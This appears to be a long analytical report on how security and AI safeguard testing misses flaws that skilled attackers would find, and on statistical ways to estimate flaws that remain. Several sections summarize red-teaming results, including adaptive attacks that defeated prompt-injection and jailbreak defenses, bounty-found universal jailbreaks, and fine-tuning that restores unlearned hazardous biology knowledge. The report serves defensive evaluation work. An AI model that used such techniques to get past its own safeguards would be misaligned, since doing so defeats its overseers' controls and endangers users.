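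Researchers responded by testing their defenses harder. In 2017 almost no published defense had faced an adaptive attack by its own makers, but by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined 13 recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke every one. One defense's accuracy fell to 0.16%, from the 50.0% its makers had reported. Another, designed to detect altered images, had caught 71.4% of them in its makers' tests but caught none in the new ones.

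In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used only published techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the makers' own. Their advantage came from studying each defense's paper and code, working out why the original test might have missed something, and building an attack for that defense alone. Many of the makers had instead reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense. Some had also stopped too soon. The makers of the defense with 50.0% accuracy ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the makers, and all but one team replied, each agreeing that the attacks worked.

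### Defenses for language models

Defenses meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections have failed in the same way. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 such defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the makers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program that they had not adjusted to the defense. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that screen for prompt injections, still let through 71% of the attacks.

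The table gives two examples from each re-evaluation. In the last column, lower numbers are worse for the first four defenses and higher numbers are worse for the last two.

| Year | Defense | What the figures measure | Earlier or static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | Accuracy under attack | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | Accuracy under attack | 46% | 9% |
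| 2020 | k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | The Odds Are Odd | Altered images detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| 2025 | Spotlighting | Attacks that succeed | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| 2025 | MetaSecAlign | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended models. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded in none of the contest's scenarios, so an owner who tested only with those attacks would have found no weakness, but the participants between them succeeded in every scenario. On a selection of these scenarios, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human result pools hundreds of people's attempts, so it is weak evidence of what one attacker could do in a few hours.

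Against a defense called MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. Full knowledge of the defense raised that to 95%, so most of the attacker's success here came from repeated attempts.

Testers can also overrate a defense by giving it information it would not have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that let a defense read the plain request behind a disguised attack, although a deployed system would see only the disguised version. Correcting this reduced the largest benefit measured in the paper, a 63-point drop in attack success, to a statistically insignificant three points.

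A defense that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested one of its safeguards more thoroughly than most academic teams can. Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen the user's prompts and the main model's answers, chiefly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private bug bounty in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten questions on a forbidden list. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them found one.

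The version they attacked was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions to get through. Together, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. The first person got through all eight questions after five days. Four people eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

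Nearly twice as many people took part in the public test, though total hours rose by only about a quarter. More people may have tried more kinds of attack, but the comparison can't show this because Anthropic had also changed the questions and the system, and the less strict filter may simply have been easier to beat.

The public result was not very surprising given the private one. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no earlier opinion who sees a system withstand 3,000 hours of attack should give it a 3,000/6,700 chance, or 45%, of withstanding another 3,700. This estimate is rough because it treats every hour of attack as equal and ignores the changes to the system. Even with these generous assumptions, the private test did not make the safeguard likely to survive the public one.

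Anthropic has since built a version that costs less to run and refuses fewer harmless requests. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues tested it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), using human attackers recruited with help from the bug-bounty company HackerOne. The attackers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, but the public had spent more than twice as long on the earlier version. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

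### How often tested defenses fail

Historians write about Enigma because it failed. They have much less reason to write about a cipher that stayed secure or an embassy typewriter that was never bugged. Famous failures can therefore show how tests go wrong, but not how often. A reader who relied on them alone would conclude that testing is worthless.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding failures. The British government did not admit until 1974 that it had read Germany's ciphers on a massive scale, so a public list of successful defenses drawn up in 1960 might well have included Enigma. Some defenses that appear to hold today may have failed without their owners finding out, especially when the attacker gains more by staying quiet.

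The machine-learning studies are better evidence of how often defenses fail because they report how many the researchers tried. Across the three studies, 32 of 34 defenses failed at least partly. Athalye and colleagues covered every defense at one conference that met their criteria, but they excluded two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers without inside knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, skipped those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, and reported every result. Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defenses that covered a range of techniques, which is sensible for testing an argument but does not produce a random sample.

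Even if the 13 defenses in the 2020 result were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about a fifth of similar defenses being sound. If 20.6% were sound, a sample of 13 would still contain no sound ones about 5% of the time. All 34 defenses were also research proposals in a young field, so their failure rate can't be applied to a login server that runs mature software, or to ciphers, some of which have survived decades of public attack.

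Adversarial training is the clearest case of a defense that held. Developers generate new attacks throughout a model's training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested two versions in 2018 and could not disprove either team's claims, but those claims were modest. Even the stronger version classified only 47% of images correctly under attack. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the method as robust in practice, though it works poorly on large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of alteration that were absent from training. Other researchers tried to improve adversarial training by adding a second defense, which sometimes made it worse. The defense that fell from 50.0% to 0.16% was one of these combinations.

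The two spy stories also include apparent successes, though both are harder to judge. To protect its replacement equipment on the way to Moscow, the NSA used special coatings, sealed bags and staples with microscopic markings. As far as the agency knows, the Soviets never tampered with any of it, but this is another null result, and it depends on the agency's ability to recognize tampering.

German cryptanalysts, who had captured several machines without their rotors at Dunkirk, also appear not to have broken Typex, the British counterpart to Enigma. After the war, they explained their failure by arguing that even Enigma was unreadable.

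## Giving testers more access, time and inside knowledge

An owner who cannot find testers as skilled as the attacker can give ordinary testers advantages that the attacker would have to work to get. The company with the login server could give its three testers the source code, lend them an employee's account or pay for ten more weeks. If they still fail, the result should be stronger evidence that the server is secure, because an equally skilled attacker without these advantages would have had a harder task, though a more skilled attacker might not need them.

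Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtained everything except the key, and engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. Designs are hard to keep secret because enemies capture machines, employees change jobs, and anyone with a copy of a program can reverse-engineer it. A company that follows the principle has little reason to hide the design from its testers.

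In black-box testing, testers see only what they send to a system and what comes back. In white-box testing, they also see the system's inner workings, and in grey-box testing, they see only some of those workings.

### What each advantage replaces

Source code and design documents save testers a lot of guessing. A tester without them might send a login server thousands of odd user names and watch for a crash, while one with the code can find the line that copies the name into memory and see that nothing checks its length. An attacker could get the same knowledge by stealing the code or by studying the compiled program for months. But the tester still has to recognize the flaw. The developers of seL4 knew every line of their own code, yet this knowledge did not lead them to the timing differences that Spectre exploits.

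In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with control of a computer inside the network, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment. The company doesn't have to guess whether a highly skilled attacker could get that far, because the test assumes it, even if getting there would take luck or a flaw that none of the testers could have found. But the testers still have to use their own skill to get from that computer to a target such as the payroll system, and a more skilled attacker would be better at that step too.

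Testers who are given an insider's account do not need to get access through bribery, blackmail or theft. But they still lack what a real insider learns over the years, such as which manager approves payments without reading them.

The company can also switch off one defense and test the rest, much as cryptographers attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. If the testers fail while the server's intrusion alarm is off, they would probably have failed with it on. If they succeed, the company learns which attack the alarm has to stop, but not whether the alarm would stop it.

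Giving testers more time partly makes up for the patience of a real attacker. They can follow up weak leads, build their own tools and try again after an update. Mostly, this makes them less likely to miss flaws they were already able to find, although people who study a system for months may also learn to find new kinds.

For AI models, the most revealing access is to the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Testers who have them can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use those calculations to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own examples, to bring out abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting past all of them. With these kinds of access, testers need much less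 skill at writing prompts, but they still need to know which abilities are dangerous and how to recognize them.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have written several of these advantages into their rules. In threat-led penetration testing, a red team imitates the attackers most likely to threaten a particular institution. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), the method used in the EU, a research firm first spends four to six weeks studying who might attack a bank and how. The bank being tested then chooses at least three attack scenarios, one of which may use methods that nobody has seen yet. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, without the knowledge of its security staff.

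The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the legal and ethical limits on testers. If the red team gets stuck, the few bank employees who know about the test can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system. Any information they provide should be something that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without those limits. A leg-up should not hand over the target or disable a security control. These rules keep the test realistic, but they also stop the bank from giving its testers more than a present-day attacker could get. The bank might need to do that if its testers are much less skilled than the real attacker.

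The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for many large financial institutions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the details. It applies to systemically important banks, central securities depositories and the largest payment companies, among others, unless the authorities decide that a test is not justified. It follows TIBER-EU closely, with the same minimums of three scenarios and 12 weeks. An outside red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each, and must supply five references. None of these requirements measures how often the team finds the flaw in a positive control.

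Britain has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* puts the average project at 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks of penetration testing. The Bank accredits the testing firms, which must employ people who have passed exams in simulated attacks. For insider scenarios, the testers and the institution agree on the type of account and its privileges. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, starting inside the network is useful because defenses there may be thinner than at the edge.

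The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 of these tests. The testers often played highly capable state attackers, but the weaknesses they exploited included unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets and help desks that did not check who was calling. Testers who can get in that way have little reason to try anything harder. The findings are useful to the banks, but they show little about how well the banks would withstand an attacker who could find rarer flaws after these were fixed.

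### How much access changes the results

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little. Testing a finite number of prompts cannot guarantee how a model will behave on all the others, and many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating what a tester with the weights could calculate directly. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, which they call outside-the-box access. Their paper is a survey and an argument, and it reports no new experiments.

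Access to a model's weights can give testers new attacks when they combine it with a search program. These searches often produce strings of apparent gibberish that make the model misbehave and that a person would be very unlikely to think of. But somebody first had to invent the search, and it looks only for the kind of failure that its operator specifies.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much access to a model's internals can matter. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B, a model with public weights, unlearn hazardous biology. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test. After the best unlearning method it scored 26%, about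 the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%. A tester who could only send prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

As few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods. Some of this fine-tuning used biology papers, which may have taught the model a few of the answers, but 16 steps is very little training to teach a subject from scratch.

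Fine-tuning generally recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack, so Che and colleagues suggest using it as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompt attacks might achieve. This is a promising way to narrow the assurance gap because testers wouldn't have to invent the attacker's prompt. However, the evidence is limited because the study mostly used prominent existing prompt attacks to stand in for unknown ones. The estimate can also be far too pessimistic for a model whose weights stay secret, since fine-tuning may recover knowledge that no prompt could.

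Black-box tests therefore still have a use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should be the minimum, because its main concern is evidence about the system that people will actually use, and a fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different system.

Some developers have since given outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers models with full, partial and no safeguards, along with design documents and the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The 183 people in its private bug bounty had found none. But the government testers also had different expertise and attacked different versions, so the comparison cannot show how much the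 access contributed. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, suggests testing versions with and without safeguards side by side, which would at least show whether the safeguards affected the results.

Time remains short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, they argue, evaluators often find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. They propose three access levels, so that a reader can tell what a result rests on:

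| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal |
| AL2 | Some internal data, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Substantial |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity, gradients and safety classifiers | Comprehensive |

Developers can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

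Even complete access does not guarantee a good test. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 image-classifier defenses whose makers had complete access to their own systems.

### One team, with and without the source code

Suppose the company fears an attacker who is more skilled than its testers but has not seen the login server's source code. It asks the same three testers to attack the server from outside and, if they fail, to try again with the code. The outside attack comes first because the testers could not forget the code once they had read it.

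As before, the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the server has a flaw this attacker could use. From outside, the testers cannot find 60% of such flaws, and they miss 10% of the rest. Reading the code might only make them more thorough, so that they miss 2% instead of 10%. Or it might reveal flaws they could not have found from outside, leaving only 25% that they cannot find. The table applies the earlier formula, b + (1 − b)mⁿ, to each case separately, using these invented figures.

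| Test | Share of flaws beyond reach (b) | Share missed within reach (m) | Belief after one failed campaign | After any number, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the code | 0.6 | 10% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| With the code, more thorough | 0.6 | 2% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| With the code, wider reach | 0.25 | 10% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

Greater thoroughness hardly changes the result. Wider reach lowers the belief considerably, but the remaining quarter comes from flaws that the testers would not recognize even while looking at the faulty line. When the testers find nothing, the company also cannot tell which of the last two rows applies. If access to the code lets them find a flaw they had missed without it, their reach has clearly grown, but the attacker may not be able to find that flaw from outside.

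The company can be more confident about an attacker who has the testers' skill and time but no source code. If the testers also attacked the running server, whose settings may not appear in the code, that attacker could use few flaws that the testers couldn't find.

A developer should be less confident that a highly skilled attacker will continue to lack access. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had neither model's weights, but developed the attacks on an open model and reused them. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of its design.

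### Why access and skill have no fixed exchange rate

Nobody has established a general rate for how many years of a tester's experience source code is worth, and the available measurements suggest that any such rate would vary widely. In the unlearning experiment, the best attack on the model itself beat the best prompt attack by 7 to 40 percentage points, depending on the unlearning method, even though the original model and the set of attacks were the same each time.

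How much access helps testers depends on why a flaw is hard to find. If a programmer has left an administrator's password in the code, a novice who can read the code will do better than an expert who cannot. If finding the flaw takes a new idea, even complete access may not help. American inspectors in Moscow could have taken the bugged typewriters apart at any time for eight years, but they did not find the bugs during that period.

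Some certification schemes add up points for an attacker's time, expertise and knowledge of a product, but the points are an agreed convention for ranking attacks. To measure how much extra access makes up for less skill, even for one kind of system, researchers would have to give testers of different skill levels different amounts of access to the same flawed targets, then see which combinations found the same flaws. Che and colleagues varied access but not skill. A fuller experiment could compare novices with the best testers alive, but it would produce no data on more skilled attackers.

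## Estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered

When testers find flaws, an owner can use the pattern of their finds to estimate how many they missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of the next catch is marked. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, and software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many flaws a code inspection missed.

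Suppose the company asks two teams to search all its software without sharing notes. Team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. Team A therefore found 12 of team B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If team B's list is a fair sample, team A also found 40% of all the flaws, so the total must be about 100. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gets there in one step, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap:

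(40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of about 97. The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. If the company decided that two of the 12 matches were different flaws, it would rise to 120.

### Flaws that neither team can find

If the software also has 150 flaws that neither team can find, the teams hand in the same two lists and the formula still gives 100. But the software now has 250 flaws, of which 192 remain undiscovered. The estimate is correct for the flaws that both teams can find, but the lists provide no information about the others.

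Even for the flaws the teams are able to find, the estimate will be too low if some are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 flaws. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Each team then finds about 40 flaws, and about 25 of these are found by both teams, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 64. The teams have found 55 different flaws, so the company thinks nine remain when the true number is 45.

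Two teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one looks mainly at the login page and the other mainly at the payroll system, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

An owner cannot detect these errors from the estimate itself. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, demonstrated this in a setting where the true total was known. The task was to count the actions of AI agents, including those missing from every log, after the programs relaying the logs had crashed. With two logs that had lost records in the same crashes, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agents had finished, raised this to 269 of 277. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical faults.)

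In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. When this extra loss reached a fifth, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

### AI reviewers that miss the same flaws

The same thing happens when AI systems look for flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 tasks, nearly all of them real code changes that had introduced a known flaw. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. From these figures, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates a total of 208 flaws. The two models had found 206 between them, so an owner who trusted the formula would conclude that about two flaws remained, when there were actually 59.

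All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the flaws may be hard, the models may share training data, the criteria for a correct answer may be too strict, or the AI judge may have made the same mistake repeatedly. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

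They also ran Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models, inside a program that Anthropic designed for security work. There it found six of the 22 missed flaws that it got to review. On the 260 tasks that both this set-up and the ordinary one completed, one found about 212 flaws and the other about 192, with 181 in common. From these counts, the formula again gives an estimate of about two remaining flaws, but the true number was 37.

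The overlap between the bugs an AI system finds and a list compiled by people depends strongly on the system. In *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts determined that 48% of the valid bugs found by Claude Opus 4.8 were already on record, compared with 15.6% for GLM-5.2 and 9.6% for GPT-5.5. For every 100 bugs on record, the formula would therefore give a total of about 208 using the Claude Opus 4.8 share and about 1,040 using the GPT-5.5 share.

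*PROBE* (2026) avoids the overlap problem by estimating the total from the rate at which maintainers fix bugs. It covers 20 software projects with 2,457 known bugs and predicts that people will have fixed between 7,200 and 9,400 bugs within ten years. This estimates what maintainers would eventually fix, and the study found that AI agents tend to find different bugs.

### Good-Turing estimates

An owner with only one tester can still make an estimate if the tester draws many samples. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 insects, 30 of which belong to species she has caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next insect will belong to a new species is 30/1,000, or 3%. The reasoning is that if each insect is compared with the other 999, exactly 30 belong to a species not found among the rest. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on Enigma.

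Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzers. Each input the fuzzer generates counts as an insect, and its species can be the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. The table shows results from the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
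| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input had crashed the program, so any path that leads to a crash must be one the fuzzer had not yet taken. The chance that the next input would cause a crash was therefore no higher than the chance that it would take a new path. Böhme calls this upper limit the residual risk.

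The last row of the table comes from another estimator, Chao1, which also uses the number of paths taken exactly twice. Its estimate of the total number of reachable paths was about 6,370 at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate.

The residual risk of 8 in 10 million applies to each input, so it adds up when a fuzzer tries about 1,400 inputs a second, as this one did. It also covers only inputs the fuzzer can produce. Böhme compares the problem to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. For example, a program may run an important part of its code only if a file begins with a particular identifying number. A fuzzer that never produces that number will never reach that code, but its residual risk will still fall as it runs.

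### Fuzzers that learn as they go

The estimate assumes that future inputs will come from the same process as past ones, so that each path keeps the same chance of appearing. AFL breaks this assumption by design. When an input takes a new path, AFL keeps it and tries variations on it, which makes similar paths more likely. About six hours into the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths found seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000. Then AFL suddenly found many more, and the estimated share of paths already found dropped steeply.

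Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer, and in his experiments it did. However, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), researchers who later developed a new estimator for fuzzers of this type showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the residual risk. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs whose reachable code is known, and checking whether the estimates change when the analyst groups the inputs differently.

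The method does not work for some testing tools. Symbolic execution, for example, analyzes a program's code and works out an input for each path it has not yet explored. Every path then appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would stay at 100% even after the tool had explored every path. Böhme excludes such tools for this reason. A person or an AI system that reads the code and reasons about how to attack it does not draw inputs at fixed rates either.

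The assumption is easier to meet when a developer tests an AI model on prompts drawn at random from one source. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on the chance of encountering a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The limit stays valid no matter how often the developer checks the results to decide whether to continue testing.

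Such estimates need a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the Good-Turing estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth after 10,000 independent samples and within half a point after a million. Neither this guarantee nor the developer's upper limit covers an attacker who chooses prompts in some other way.

The method is harder to apply to flaws that AI systems report. If a model scans the same program several times and many of its reports appear in only one scan, the method will predict that another scan would produce new ones. But *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a competing kind of scanner, notes that a model can mistake harmless code for a flaw. Unless somebody checks the reports, most of the predicted new ones may be false alarms.

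Researchers have also used these estimators to count types of flaws. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) describes a catalog of what AI systems should look for, built from about 170 analyses of past flaws. A list of categories counts as complete when its Good-Turing coverage estimate is above 95% and its Chao1 estimate of missing categories is below one. A list could have passed this test the year before Spectre without including anything like it.

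### Whether software runs out of flaws

If software has a limited stock of flaws, people should find them more slowly as the stock runs down. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first circulated in 2004. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years. If they do, finding and fixing flaws does little to reduce the number available to attackers.

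Rescorla argued in part that two people rarely find the same flaw. In *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had inferred this from the large number of bugs in software and the small number that people had found. In another online discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon argued that experts in a field tend to think alike and so will find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the conclusion did not follow. Simon's point also matters for the estimates, because experts who think alike will produce overlapping lists even when many flaws remain.

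In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found strong statistical evidence that reports of old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, became less frequent over seven and a half years and 15 versions. These flaws dated from before the first version they studied and made up 62% of all reported flaws. About 61% of the code in the latest version had not changed since before that first version. The decline started later and was slower than Ozment had estimated from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

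*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

A falling rate of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 flaw reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and fewer for two other projects. Mozilla's fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The rate may also fall because the people looking have found most of what they are able to find. It will then rise again when somebody arrives with a better method. In early 2026, for example, an AI agent found a sixteen-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that, according to *SWE-Test*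 (2026), fuzzers had run more than five million times.

AI testers may also find the remaining flaws faster. Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, expected Firefox to have drastically fewer flaws at the end of 2026 than at the start, but added that nobody knows how many Firefox has.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Governments that keep software flaws secret for use in espionage have a practical reason to know how often others find the same ones. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study from the research organization RAND, examined a private collection of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) covering 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

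*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. Of the flaws in its records of reports to software makers, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. These figures are revised; the original version, published three months earlier, reported an overall rate that reached 19.6% in 2016.

The studies measured different things. RAND started from flaws that skilled people had found and kept secret, while Herr and colleagues started from flaws that people had chosen to report, in popular products that many researchers examine. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. That would be surprising if people were searching independently, so they may have been looking at the same new code or using the same new tool.

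Critics questioned the RAND figures in particular. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that RAND's collection of flaws was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND had measured how often flaws became public. That measure would miss a flaw also found by a foreign intelligence agency, which has no reason to publish it. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security firm Exodus, put the average life of a zero-day closer to one year.

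The rediscovery rate, the share of stockpiled flaws that outsiders also find, can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If outsiders find 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, and the stockpile is a fair sample, then they find about 5.7% of all such flaws that year. For every 100 they find, there would be about 1,750 in total. But a stockpile is unlikely to be a fair sample, because its owners keep the flaws they consider most useful and least likely to be found by others.

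### Bringing in a different kind of tester

The company can check its estimate of 100 flaws by hiring a third team that works differently from the first two. Suppose the third team finds 50 flaws, and only 15 of them are among the 58 already known. The first two teams therefore found 30% of the flaws that the third team found, which implies a total of about 193. The three teams have now found 93 different flaws, so about 100 remain, more than twice the 42 implied by the earlier estimate.

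If different testers find mostly different flaws, many flaws probably remain, unless the testers were looking in different places. High overlap is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that few flaws remain or that the testers miss the same kinds of flaws. Of the two GPT models in the code-review study, the stronger found 144 of the 148 flaws that the weaker one found, but both missed another 59.

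The new estimate of 193, like the old one, leaves out flaws that none of the three teams could find. The three lists would be the same even if a more capable AI system could find another 500. The company would have to run that system, or a similarly capable one, on its own software to find out.

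## What stronger AI testers found in software already tested

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic instead gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

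People had been reviewing and fuzzing much of this software for years. The new model therefore created a natural experiment, meaning that events produced something close to a controlled comparison without anyone planning one. The software stayed much the same while the tester became stronger, so a new flaw in old code is one that the earlier tests had missed. (AI models have also found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, as Anthropic reported, and, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), long-missed bugs in libraries whose security properties they were trying to prove.)

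*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the tests. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check, and reported any flaw it found, with an input that demonstrated it. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers assigned each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

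### Two models on the same targets

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. These projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a fuzzer can feed data into a program. Each model gets one run at each entry point. The researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

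Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten fully patched targets, out of 7,000 entry points, so most attempts still failed. But if the owners of those ten programs had tested them with Opus 4.6 in March, they would almost certainly have seen nothing worse than a minor crash.

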